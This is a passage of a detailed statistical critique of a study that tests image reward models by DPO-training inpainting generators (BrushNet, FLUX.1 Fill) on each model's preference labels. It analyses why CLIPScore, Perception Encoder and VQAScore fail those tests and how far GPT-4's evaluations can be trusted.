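| CLIPScore | **26.233** | 26.244 | 26.239 | **27.072** | 27.103 | 27.078 |
| Aesthetic | 6.432 | 6.429 | 6.431 | 5.478 | 5.458 | 5.459 |
| ImageReward | 12.823 | 12.760 | 12.772 | 5.001 | 4.910 | 4.955 |
| PickScore | 22.341 | 22.327 | 22.328 | 21.223 | 21.211 | 21.211 |
| HPSv2 | 27.605 | 27.476 | 27.475 | 24.202 | 24.076 | 24.100 |
| VQAScore | **9.075** | 9.081 | 9.077 | **8.020** | 8.012 | 8.030 |
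| UnifiedReward | 3.366 | 3.360 | 3.356 | 2.517 | 2.485 | 2.491 |
| Perception Encoder | 25.951 | 25.945 | 25.944 | **26.818** | 26.834 | 26.838 |
| HPSv3 | 6.106 | 6.055 | 6.056 | 2.568 | 2.470 | 2.490 |

The differences, ranks and ratios below are calculated from the published scores. Those scores are given to three decimals, so rounding alone can change a difference by up to 0.001.

### The seven failures

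CLIPScore fails with FLUX.1 Fill on both benchmarks. On each, it gives the generator trained on its own pairs the lowest of the twelve scores in that column of the full table. The other eleven scores are for the baseline, the random control, and the generators trained on pairs from the other eight reward models and Ensemble.

With BrushNet, CLIPScore passes on both benchmarks, but its labels account for little of the larger gain, on EditBench. There, it scores the generator trained on its labels 0.373 above the baseline. It scores the random control, which was trained on pairs with no preference information, 0.294 above the baseline, nearly four-fifths as much.

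Perception Encoder fails only one of its four tests, the one with FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench. Here too, it gives the generator trained on its labels the lowest of the twelve scores. That generator is the only one of the ten trained generators that it scores below the baseline or the control.

VQAScore has the worst record. In all four tests, it scores the model trained on its own preference labels below the random control. On BrushBench, it also scores that model below the baseline with both BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues cite the FLUX.1 Fill results when they report the failures, but VQAScore's clearest failure is with BrushNet on BrushBench, where the model trained on its labels gets 9.038 and the baseline gets 9.060.

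VQAScore's two EditBench failures are less clear. With BrushNet, the generator trained on its labels beats the baseline by 0.109 and loses only to the random control. But VQAScore gives that control 6.917, higher than its score for any of the ten trained generators. Every labeller would fail this comparison, so it is weak evidence about VQAScore's labels in particular.

With FLUX.1 Fill, whether the generator trained on VQAScore's preferences beats the untrained baseline depends on which published number is right. The trained generator has a VQAScore of 8.020 on EditBench. The untrained one has 8.012 in the table that compares reward models, but 8.021 in the table that compares finished inpainting systems. One of these two figures is probably a slip, since the other 17 reward-model scores for the untrained generator agree across the tables, and the longer version of the paper doesn't correct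 it. In either case, the trained generator scores below the random control's 8.030.

### Are the shortfalls larger than noise?

Neither version of the study gives error bars for the nine reward models or repeats the training of each labeller's generator with new random seeds. Yuan and colleagues give standard deviations for two outside evaluators, GPT-4 and the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL, but only when comparing finished inpainting systems. They describe CLIPScore and Perception Encoder as less effective evaluators on "small-scale benchmarks", but don't estimate how much a small benchmark could shift the averages.

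One rough measure of noise in the tables is the gap between the baseline and the random control, which shows how far a score can move without informative labels. The next table compares this gap with the seven failures.

| Failed test | Own minus baseline | Own minus control | Gap between baseline and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | −0.011 | −0.006 | 0.005 |
| CLIPScore, FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | −0.031 | −0.006 | 0.025 |
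| Perception Encoder, FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | −0.016 | −0.020 | 0.004 |
| VQAScore, BrushNet, BrushBench | −0.022 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| VQAScore, BrushNet, EditBench | +0.109 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| VQAScore, FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | −0.006 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| VQAScore, FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | +0.008 or −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.018 or 0.009 |

Most of the shortfalls against the control are about as large as the gap or smaller, but Perception Encoder's is five times the gap. However, each gap comes from a single random training run, and two scores can be close by luck. By the same measure, Perception Encoder's three passes look at least as well supported as its one failure, because its own generator beats the higher of the two reference points by nine, eight and six times the gap.

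A change on EditBench is detectable if it is at least about 0.13 times the standard deviation of the change across images. CLIPScore's shortfall of 0.031 against the baseline would therefore be detectable only if that standard deviation were below about 0.24 points. The limit is about 0.05 for CLIPScore's shortfall of 0.006 against the control, about 0.12 for Perception Encoder's shortfall of 0.016 against the baseline, and about 0.8 for HPSv2's gain of 0.102 over the control. Neither version includes scores for individual images, so readers can't tell which of these changes are detectable.

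Some of the shortfalls are small compared with the gains of the study's final systems. On EditBench, the final FLUX.1 Fill system, trained on Ensemble's pairs with tuned settings, gains 0.710 in CLIPScore and 0.783 in Perception Encoder's score. CLIPScore's and Perception Encoder's shortfalls from the baseline on that benchmark are 4 percent and 2 percent of those gains. VQAScore's shortfall with BrushNet on BrushBench is relatively much larger. Its own generator scores 0.022 below the baseline, while the final BrushNet system scores only 0.033 above it.

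### What chance could produce

Six of the nine reward models passed all four tests, so it's fairly certain that labelling raised the labeller's own score for most of them, even though some of the margins are tiny. If the labels had no effect, and a reward model's own score, the baseline and the control came out in random order, the own score would be the highest one time in three. A reward model would then pass all four tests with a probability of 1 in 81 if the results were independent. They probably aren't, because the two benchmarks score the same trained generator. But even if the benchmarks always agreed, the probability would be 1 in 9, and on average only one of the nine reward models would pass all four tests by luck.

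Chance could easily produce the other three records. CLIPScore's own generator scores above both reference points in two tests and below both in the other two. VQAScore's generator never scores above both. If the labels had no effect and the four results were independent, that would happen about 20 percent of the time, and the generator would score below the control in all four tests about 6 percent of the time. The second figure would rise to 25 percent if the two benchmarks always agreed.

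The published scores therefore don't show that any of the three reward models scores its own generator lower than it would score an untrained one. For VQAScore, they support the weaker claim that its labels produced no visible gain in its own score, which is still a failure under the modest reading. CLIPScore shows no clear gain either, because both times it passes with BrushNet, it passes by less than the gap between baseline and control. The verdict on Perception Encoder is the least secure of the three, since it depends on one test out of four. The abstract of *Image Inpainting with Preference Alignment*, the conference version, nonetheless states without qualification that some of the reward models "are not reliable evaluators".

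### Close calls among the reward models that pass

The same noise affects some of the passes. On BrushBench, Aesthetic gives its own FLUX.1 Fill generator 6.432 and the random control 6.431, a difference that could come from rounding. On EditBench, ImageReward's FLUX.1 Fill generator beats the control by 0.046, while the baseline and control differ by 0.045. On BrushBench, UnifiedReward's FLUX.1 Fill generator beats the baseline by 0.006, while the baseline and control differ by 0.004.

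A more cautious rule could count a pass only when the own score beats the higher reference point by at least twice the gap. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it separates large margins from small ones. The table below shows the results and where each reward model ranks its own generator among the ten trained generators. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Reward model | Tests passed | Passed by twice the gap | Rank: BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
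|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PickScore | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| HPSv3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Aesthetic | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8= | 2 |
| ImageReward | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5= | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5= | 4 | 3 |
| Perception Encoder | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| CLIPScore | 2 | 0 | 5= | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| VQAScore | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8= | 5 |

HPSv2, PickScore and HPSv3 pass all four tests under the cautious rule. Perception Encoder passes three, as do Aesthetic, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which the study keeps as evaluators. In the one test each model does not pass, Perception Encoder's own generator falls below both reference points, while the other three models' generators come out slightly above.

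### The stricter reading

Only HPSv2 passes every time if passing means scoring its own generator above all the others. Its narrowest margin is with BrushNet on BrushBench, where it scores its own generator 27.818 and Ensemble's 27.797. PickScore, Aesthetic and CLIPScore each pass once. That makes 7 passes in 36 tests, compared with between three and four expected by chance.

The stricter reading also changes which reward models fail. CLIPScore, which the study drops, ranks its own BrushNet generator first on EditBench. ImageReward, UnifiedReward and HPSv3, which the study keeps, never rank their own generators first. UnifiedReward ranks its own BrushNet generator eighth on BrushBench, behind even the one trained on CLIPScore's pairs. Aesthetic ranks its own FLUX.1 Fill generator last on BrushBench, tied with the generators trained on CLIPScore's and VQAScore's pairs.

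Some of these results depend on Ensemble, which is only a labeller. Without its generators in the ranking, Aesthetic, PickScore and HPSv3 would each gain a first place, bringing the total to 10 out of 36. HPSv2 would still be the only reward model with four first places.

HPSv2 never fails the test, partly because the generators trained on its preferences also score well with other reward models. The HPSv2-trained generator is first or tied for first among the ten trained generators in 13 of the other eight reward models' 32 columns. PickScore, for example, scores the FLUX.1 Fill trained on HPSv2's pairs higher than the one trained on PickScore's own pairs, by 22.356 to 22.341 on BrushBench and by 21.232 to 21.223 on EditBench.

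## Why do they fail?

CLIPScore, Perception Encoder and VQAScore measure how well a picture matches its caption. CLIPScore and Perception Encoder compare embeddings, while VQAScore uses a vision-language model's answer to a question.

### How the three scores arise

For CLIPScore, CLIP turns the picture into a vector $u$ and the caption into a vector $v$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

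$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The CLIPScores of about 26 in the inpainting tables are presumably cosines of about 0.26 multiplied by 100. Perception Encoder is a newer network of the same kind, and its scores, also around 26, are presumably calculated the same way.

Both networks learned by contrastive training on pictures with captions. In its usual form, the loss for picture $i$ in a batch is

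$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $v_i$ is the picture's own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss separates them. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. A network can get a low loss by telling a dog on a beach from a bowl of soup. It gets little practice at the task the inpainting study sets it, where 16 pictures share one caption and the network has to find the best match.

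*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) computes VQAScore, which it also uses as a training reward, by asking a model called CLIP-FlanT5-XXL whether the figure shows the caption's text and taking the probability of the word "Yes". A probability can't exceed 1, so values like 9.06 in the inpainting tables are presumably probabilities multiplied by 10. The single question covers the entire caption but doesn't mention quality, so a picture of a dog with a badly drawn paw could still score highly.

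### The inpainting study's explanation

Yuan and colleagues suggest that CLIPScore and Perception Encoder fail because their contrastive pre-training is large but "potentially coarse". They blame VQAScore's failure on its simplistic question format. Neither version of the study tests these hypotheses.

Coarse pre-training can't be the full explanation, because Aesthetic, PickScore and HPSv2 also build on CLIP and pass all 12 of their tests. PickScore is the closest comparison to CLIPScore, since both compare an image embedding with a text embedding. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) explains that CLIPScore uses CLIP without retraining, while PickScore first tunes it on people's pairwise comparisons of generated images. If CLIP's original training was too coarse for this test, further training on human choices seems to have fixed the problem.

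Aesthetic fits the hypothesis less well. It predicts human ratings from CLIP's image embedding, so the embedding must contain enough detail to rank 16 fillings of the same hole in a way that a generator can learn from. If something is too coarse, it is more likely the comparison with the caption than the image embedding.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) also compared these scores as rewards, outside inpainting, by training an image generator with plain CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 in turn. All three made the pictures more realistic and detailed, but the improvement with plain CLIP was limited, which the paper attributes to CLIP's lack of alignment with human preferences. The comparison concerns how the pictures looked, so it doesn't show whether plain CLIP's own score went up.

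### Text match or human training?

The three failing reward models were also all trained without human judgements of pictures. By contrast, Aesthetic learned from human ratings, and ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 learned from human preferences. Yuan and colleagues say that UnifiedReward judges image generation and image understanding but don't give its training data, so their account confirms the pattern for eight of the nine models.

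If UnifiedReward does belong with the other five, the split is exact. Three reward models picked at random from the nine would be these three one time in 84. That is some evidence that luck isn't the only explanation, though the evidence is weaker because the pattern was noticed after the results were in.

The failing models differ from the others in two ways, and either could explain why they fail. They were not trained on human judgements, and they measure only how well a picture matches its caption, whereas the others respond at least partly to how good the picture looks. If the second difference is the cause, the match would be hard to improve even with a scorer trained on millions of human judgements of it, because each caption calls for a different change.

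One column of the published tables, CLIPScore on EditBench, fits the pattern closely. The untrained FLUX.1 Fill scores 27.103. Generators trained on pairs from CLIPScore, Perception Encoder and VQAScore score slightly lower (27.072, 27.088 and 27.101), while those trained on pairs from the other six reward models and from Ensemble score higher (27.121 to 27.223). Training on Aesthetic's pairs raised CLIPScore by 0.097, even though Aesthetic doesn't take the caption as input. Perhaps clearer, better-composed pictures are easier for CLIP to match with their captions.

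But this doesn't happen with BrushNet. There, the generator trained on CLIPScore's preferences gets the highest CLIPScore on EditBench, and the one trained on Aesthetic's comes second from last among the ten trained generators. The column is therefore a reason to take the pattern seriously, but it would be a mistake to draw strong conclusions from it.

### Sixteen pictures for one caption

A more specific version of the text-match explanation is that the 16 candidates may match the prompt about equally well, because they differ only in the random seed. If the prompt asks for a red car, most of the fillings will probably contain one. Everything outside the mask is identical, which makes the scores still more alike if the reward model scores the complete picture. *Preference-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Pluralistic Image Inpainting* also describes existing inpainting systems as conservative,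 with limited diversity. The highest and lowest CLIPScores could therefore reflect incidental details, such as the texture of the road, rather than how well the image matches the prompt.

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support from different generators, ones that need only a few denoising steps. It trained them with reinforcement learning, and CLIPScore varied little between pictures for the same prompt (standard deviation about 0.01). With default settings, runs using methods that compare pictures within a group ended with a lower CLIPScore than they started with. Giving CLIPScore more weight in the reward or using larger groups raised the final score. This resembles a failed oracle test that better settings could fix, but CLIPScore was only one part of the reward, and the other parts may have pulled it down.

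*Optimizing Multi-Round Enhanced Training in Diffusion Models for Improved Preference Understanding* (2025) likewise reports that CLIP scores vary less across several generators than its own preference scores do, and concludes that CLIP scores miss finer differences. This is weak evidence, because scores on different scales can vary by different amounts regardless of how well they detect such differences.

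A small spread in scores between pictures for the same prompt isn't enough to make DPO fail, because DPO pairs record only which picture won. It does matter in Lin and colleagues' method, which subtracts the prompt's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the entire batch. If a score varies mainly between prompts, that division shrinks its signal.

For DPO, the important question is how much of the spread comes from real differences in text match. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its real match and an unrelated incidental part, both normally distributed, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that comes from the real match. The best and worst of 16 scores are on average 3.53 standard deviations apart. Treating the gap as fixed at that value, the probability that the preferred picture really is the better match is about

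$$\Phi\!\left(3.53\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.1$, nine-tenths of the variance is incidental, yet about 80 percent of the pairs are still in the right order. The figure falls to 60 percent only when $\rho$ is about 0.01. Choosing the extremes protects the labels from a lot of noise, so "mostly noise" doesn't mean useless labels.

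The incidental part can also help a reward model pass. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language reward models that give different scores to equally good answers, a fault the paper calls oversensitivity. In one example, where the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a reward model gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles, and gives Jack Sock, who didn't, −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a model in training can learn and exploit such differences, so they aren't just noise to average out.

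If a model could learn CLIPScore's incidental preferences in this way, training on them would raise its CLIPScore even if its pictures matched their captions no better. So the noise explanation requires differences that are both irrelevant to the caption and too irregular to carry over to new prompts. The argument for the oracle test would then fail at the step from the training prompts to the benchmark.

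Two results suggest that CLIPScore contains some signal. Ma and colleagues raised CLIPScore just by choosing among starting noises, so the choice of noise can clearly change the score, at least for text-to-image generation without a mask. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimised CLIPScore while generating each picture, without training the generator. Its method also reached the highest VQAScore on all three generators it tried, although it did not optimise VQAScore, so the higher CLIPScores probably reflected better matches between picture and prompt. Unlike the oracle test, neither experiment required the generator to learn anything that would carry over to another prompt.

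### Was the training too weak?

The argument for the oracle test also requires DPO to measurably raise the labeller's score. The inpainting runs used a very low learning rate, and their effect differed greatly between the two generators. The table below estimates the effect of the labels as each reward model's score for its own generator minus its score for the random control.

| Reward model | BrushNet, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
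|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 0.053 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.019 |
| ImageReward | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.759 | 0.046 |
| PickScore | 0.124 | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| HPSv2 | 0.317 | 0.130 | 0.675 | 0.102 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| HPSv3 | 0.276 | 0.050 | 0.438 | 0.078 |
| CLIPScore | 0.020 | −0.006 | 0.079 | −0.006 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.093 | −0.020 |
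| VQAScore | −0.012 | −0.002 | −0.038 | −0.010 |

Five of the seven failures are with FLUX.1 Fill, which the default settings evidently changed much less than BrushNet. For the six reward models that pass, the effect is smaller with FLUX.1 Fill than with BrushNet in all 12 comparisons, by a median factor of about six.

This may be why CLIPScore fails only with FLUX.1 Fill. With BrushNet, its labels have a small positive effect on both benchmarks. For the other reward models, the effect is typically six times smaller with FLUX.1 Fill than with BrushNet. If the same were true of CLIPScore, its effect with FLUX.1 Fill would be about 0.003 on BrushBench and 0.013 on EditBench. A decrease of 0.01 to 0.02 would then be enough to produce the −0.006 in the table for both benchmarks. Uninformative training alone changed FLUX.1 Fill's CLIPScore by comparable amounts.

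Training that used no preference information also helped CLIPScore's labels pass with BrushNet, since the random control gained CLIPScore on both benchmarks. With FLUX.1 Fill, the control lost a little on both, which made passing slightly harder.

The same account fits Perception Encoder less neatly. Its labels have a positive effect in three columns, but explaining the fourth requires a disturbance of about 0.036, nine times the gap between its baseline and control in that column.

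FLUX.1 Fill's candidates may also have been more alike, which would make the preference pairs less informative. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar case. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, it produced less varied preference pairs, and a method that chose the best and worst samples with CLIP encoders brought no further improvement. Neither version of the inpainting study reports how much the candidates varied, so this explanation is a guess.

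#### The tuned run

The study's final FLUX.1 Fill system is the strongest evidence that the default training was weak. Yuan and colleagues trained it on Ensemble's pairs at a learning rate of 1e-5, a hundred times the default, with the same $\beta$ of 2000. The table compares this system with the untrained generator and the default run on the same pairs.

| Score for FLUX.1 Fill | Untrained | Ensemble, default | Ensemble, tuned |
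|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, BrushBench | 26.244 | 26.239 | 26.436 |
| CLIPScore, EditBench | 27.103 | 27.158 | 27.813 |
| Perception Encoder, BrushBench | 25.945 | 25.963 | 26.096 |
| Perception Encoder, EditBench | 26.834 | 26.905 | 27.617 |
| VQAScore, BrushBench | 9.081 | 9.082 | 9.152 |
| VQAScore, EditBench | 8.012 or 8.021 | 8.036 | 8.434 |

All three scores rise on both benchmarks, so they can reflect a larger change. At the default learning rate, Ensemble's pairs left CLIPScore slightly below the baseline, which would look like a failure if the pairs had been meant to raise it. With the tuned settings, pairs from the same labeller brought a gain of 0.192 (first row). A score just below the baseline after a weak run is therefore poor evidence of what the labels can do.

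The tuned run isn't an oracle test, though. Most of the reward models behind Ensemble's rankings were trained on human judgements, and training on the pairs CLIPScore labelled might still fail to raise CLIPScore at any learning rate. The final system may also have trained on more pairs than the default run.

These settings seem to matter, since GPT-4 gave the BrushNet system 72.442 on EditBench with fixed, moderate settings and 61.186 with tuned ones. Yuan and colleagues say that tuning is "not critical", because Ensemble's generators still beat the untrained ones on GPT-4's scores with the same fixed settings. But the fixed learning rate was 1e-6, ten times the rate in the oracle tests.

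The best settings also differed between labellers, so it is hard to guess what the failing models needed. The search led to a higher learning rate for FLUX.1 Fill than for BrushNet with Ensemble, but a lower one with HPSv2 (1e-6 for FLUX.1 Fill and 1e-5 for BrushNet). The two generators also used different batch sizes, so they didn't see the same amount of data in 2,000 training steps.

Weak training is a known complaint about DPO for image generators. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that Diffusion-DPO tends to change Stable Diffusion 1.5's images only subtly, and attributes this to limited exploration.

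### VQAScore needs a different explanation

With BrushNet, VQAScore's labels had a negative estimated effect on both benchmarks, even though the same training settings produced clear gains for most of the other reward models. Weak training therefore doesn't explain VQAScore's result, and the failures of the three models probably don't have a single cause.

A ceiling may explain why VQAScore fails on BrushBench, where its average for the untrained generators is about 0.91 out of 1. But it doesn't seem to explain why VQAScore also fails on EditBench, where its averages are only 0.68 for BrushNet and 0.80 for FLUX.1 Fill. Averages also don't look stuck on a third benchmark, from *I Dream My Painting*, where the tuned FLUX.1 Fill system raised VQAScore from 0.867 to 0.903, CLIPScore from 24.194 to 25.500 and Perception Encoder's score from 26.627 to 28.868.

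A ceiling could do more damage when VQAScore chooses the pairs. An average of 0.906 could come from nine pictures in ten scoring 0.99 and one in ten scoring 0.15. For a prompt the generator handles easily, all 16 candidates would score about 0.99, and the winner might beat the loser by 0.991 to 0.989. DPO would treat this pair exactly like one scored 0.9 and 0.1. If most training prompts were easy, the choice of winner would be close to random in most of VQAScore's pairs.

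*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* avoids treating near-ties as decisive wins. It converts two VQAScores $s$ and $s'$ into a win probability, $s^{\alpha}/(s^{\alpha} + s'^{\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the probability. With $\alpha = 1$, scores of 0.991 and 0.989 give a win probability of 50.05 percent, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 90 percent. The method then trains on differences between averaged win probabilities.

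The published scores offer some support for the idea that VQAScore's labels were near-random. On BrushBench, all nine reward models score the BrushNet trained on VQAScore's pairs within 0.034 of the random control. On EditBench, the two differ more. ImageReward gives the VQAScore-trained model −0.800 and the control −1.136, so the labels can't have been purely random, unless a single random run is too few to show how much scores vary by chance.

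Yuan and colleagues later removed VQAScore from Ensemble's panel and retrained both final systems. On BrushBench, the average VQAScore rose from 9.152 to 9.186 for the FLUX.1 Fill system and fell from 9.093 to 9.082 for the BrushNet system. If training on VQAScore's rankings reliably raised a generator's VQAScore, both averages should have fallen.

This account is consistent with the study's complaint that the question is too simple, but it is more specific. The answer to a yes-or-no question may be a sensible measure of whether a picture shows what the caption describes, but useless for ranking 16 pictures that all show it.

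### Small benchmarks and chance

The remaining explanations concern the precision of the benchmark averages. EditBench is small, but three of the seven failures are on BrushBench, and the other six reward models passed on the same images. A benchmark needs more images to detect a smaller change. The failing reward models' labels had very small effects, so weak training and a small benchmark could together explain the failures.

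Most of the shortfalls are also small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone wouldn't explain why the models that fall short are the three that measure only text match. The most plausible explanation for CLIPScore and Perception Encoder is a combination of a weak labelling signal, a training run that barely changed FLUX.1 Fill, and some bad luck. For VQAScore, near-ties among the candidates are a better guess, but the evidence for them is indirect.

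### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment, which needs no new training, is to have each trained generator produce new pictures for its own BrushData training prompts and have its labeller score them. If CLIPScore rises on those prompts but not on the benchmarks, the generator learned something that didn't carry over. If it doesn't rise on the training prompts either, the DPO run was too weak or pushed the generator in the wrong direction.

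Rescoring the existing candidates would show how noisy the labels are. Researchers could crop each picture by a few pixels, or reword the caption without changing its meaning, and check whether the same candidates still come first and last. If the order often changes, the pairs depend on incidental details. Publishing the 16 scores for each prompt would also show how many of VQAScore's pairs are near-ties.

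Repeating the runs for the three failing models at learning rates of 1e-6 and 1e-5 would test whether weak training explains the failures. Each run needs a random control trained at the same rate. If the models' own scores then rise clearly above the control, the published failures reflect the training settings. Several runs with different seeds, and scores for individual images, would settle how much of the result is due to chance.

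For VQAScore, one training run could use only prompts where the best and worst candidates differ by at least, say, 0.2, which would remove the near-ties without changing the question. A second run could keep all the prompts but split each caption into several questions about objects, colours and positions. If only the second change helped, that would support the study's hypothesis about the question format.

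Testing the two explanations of the wider pattern would require new reward models. One would be a CLIP-based scorer trained only on human judgements of text match, from people told to ignore how attractive the picture is. If it failed as CLIPScore does, the problem would be text match, but if it passed, the problem would be CLIPScore's lack of human training. A scorer that measures only average brightness would be easier to build and would involve no human training. If it passed all four tests, human training couldn't be necessary for passing.

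## Can a reward model that fails still label good training data?

*Image Inpainting with Preference Alignment* claims in its abstract that most reward models give valid scores for building preference data, even if some are unreliable evaluators. In the body, the paper argues that two of the three reward models that fail the oracle test, CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, remain useful for labelling larger training sets although they evaluate poorly on small benchmarks. It makes no such claim for the third, VQAScore.

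Checking this requires an outside judge, because a labeller that can't evaluate can't tell us whether its own labels worked. The study uses GPT-4.

### GPT-4's scores for the three labellers

GPT-4 receives the input image, the mask, the prompt and one finished result. It gives three sub-scores and explains each in a sentence or two. The table shows the average totals out of 100.

| Labeller | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
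|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 79.391 | 57.046 | 83.935 | 66.979 |
| Chance (random control) | 79.177 | 56.753 | 83.517 | 66.942 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.277 | 57.254 | 84.022 | 68.024 |
| CLIPScore | 79.661 | 57.539 | 83.942 | 66.997 |
| VQAScore | 78.877 | 56.975 | 83.854 | 66.793 |
| Best of all ten labellers | 82.726 | 59.550 | 84.699 | 68.186 |

The claim holds best for Perception Encoder, whose generators beat both reference points in all four columns. The last column covers FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench, the only oracle test that Perception Encoder fails. It gives the generator trained on its labels the lowest of twelve scores there, while GPT-4 ranks the same generator third of the ten trained ones, ahead of those trained on pairs from Ensemble and PickScore.

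The generators trained on CLIPScore's labels also beat both reference points every time. Their gains over the baseline are 0.270 and 0.493 points out of 100 with BrushNet, but only 0.007 and 0.018 with FLUX.1 Fill, which are too small to matter in practice.

The claim fails for VQAScore. GPT-4 ranks the generators trained on VQAScore's labels below the baseline in all four columns, and last among the ten trained generators each time. If ranks were random, a given labeller would come last in all four columns one time in 10,000 if the results were independent, or one time in 100 if the two benchmarks always agreed. But against the random control, VQAScore's generators win twice and lose twice. We would expect roughly this result if VQAScore's labels carried almost no information, as they would if most of its pairs were near-ties.

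The other six reward models all beat both reference points in every column, so "most reward models" fairly describes GPT-4's scores. But all of these comparisons share one baseline and one random run, and if those two scored low by chance, every labeller would look better than it is.

The six evaluators that the study keeps make CLIPScore look like a better labeller than GPT-4's scores do. Across two benchmarks and two generators, they give 24 comparisons for each labeller. The generators trained on CLIPScore's labels score above both reference points in 23 of them and tie with the control in the other. Perception Encoder's generators score above both in 21 and VQAScore's in 17, compared with the 8 expected from a random order. Three of the six evaluators build on CLIP and may share its biases, but ImageReward and UnifiedReward don't, and they also score CLIPScore's generators above both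 reference points in all eight of their comparisons. Many of the margins are tiny, and the 24 comparisons are far from independent because they rest on only two trained generators per labeller.

The study does not directly test the claim about larger training sets. Its experiments with more candidates and more training data use only pairs from HPSv2, PickScore and Ensemble.

### How far can GPT-4's scores be trusted?

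The conference version of the study describes the idea that GPT-4 is an ideal evaluator as an "untested assumption" to be examined in the appendix. The longer version omits this caveat and adds more checks.

The main check compares GPT-4's choices with those of volunteers on 500 pairs of images, and GPT-4 preferred the same image in 86 percent of cases. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another, which would show how close 86 percent is to the best possible figure. They also don't describe how different the two images in a pair usually were. Agreement on pairs tests how well GPT-4 chooses between two pictures, as a labeller does, but the study then uses GPT-4 to compare averages that often differ by less than a point.

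In a separate user study, volunteers compared results from the final FLUX.1 Fill system with those of other inpainting systems, without knowing which was which. They broadly confirmed that the final system was better, but they didn't always rank the others as GPT-4 did. On BrushBench, GPT-4 scored HD-Painter highest among the other systems, with 85.0 points against 78.2 for PowerPaint. PowerPaint did better with the volunteers, who preferred the final system to it by 47 percent to 18, and to HD-Painter by 62 percent to 15. Each comparison used 100 pairs of results, so part of that difference may be chance.

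Yuan and colleagues also used a second judge, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Both judges rank the final systems above the untrained generators on both benchmarks, and this result holds when the weights of GPT-4's three criteria change. But the final systems were trained on Ensemble's pairs, and neither Qwen3-VL nor the volunteers compared the generators trained on pairs from the three failing reward models.

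The checks provide an estimate of noise. GPT-4's scores for the untrained generators have standard deviations of 0.375 (BrushNet) and 0.414 (FLUX.1 Fill) on BrushBench, and 1.151 and 0.463 on EditBench. The paper doesn't specify what was repeated to get these figures. Two of Perception Encoder's four gains, 0.886 and 1.045 points, are more than twice the standard deviation for the same generator and benchmark, and the other two are about a fifth of it. None of CLIPScore's gains reaches one standard deviation.

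The untrained FLUX.1 Fill baseline also has inconsistent EditBench scores, 67.465 in the table with standard deviations and 66.979 in the others. With the higher figure, Perception Encoder's gain shrinks to 0.559 and CLIPScore's generator falls 0.468 below the baseline. PickScore's and UnifiedReward's generators would also fall below it.

GPT-4's scoring scheme may also undervalue the training data these three labellers produce. The labellers measure how well a picture matches its caption, which accounts for at most 30 of the 100 points, and the untrained generators already get 25.1 and 26.3 of those on BrushBench. The final BrushNet system gained 3.663 points on that benchmark, of which 3.215 came from aesthetic quality and 0.414 from fit with the prompt. Labels that improved only the match with the caption could therefore be good training data and still barely raise GPT-4's total. Publishing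 the three sub-scores for each labeller's generator would show whether this happened.

### Evidence from changing the Ensemble

If VQAScore's labels are useless, Ensemble should improve without them. Yuan and colleagues retrained both final systems without VQAScore, and the average GPT-4 score on BrushBench rose from 83.054 to 83.659 for BrushNet and from 87.609 to 88.972 for FLUX.1 Fill, which they call a significant improvement.

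Another of their experiments suggests more caution. They kept all nine reward models but weighted each by the GPT-4 score of the generator trained on its pairs. For FLUX.1 Fill these scores differ by at most about 2 percent, so if they serve directly as weights, the ranking should change only where two candidates were almost tied. Yet the average GPT-4 score rose to 89.190, a larger gain than from dropping VQAScore. Either the pairs are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in weight, or retraining a system can move its score by more than a point by chance. The default runs changed FLUX.1 Fill much less and are probably less noisy, but Perception Encoder's gain of 1.045 also comes from a single run.

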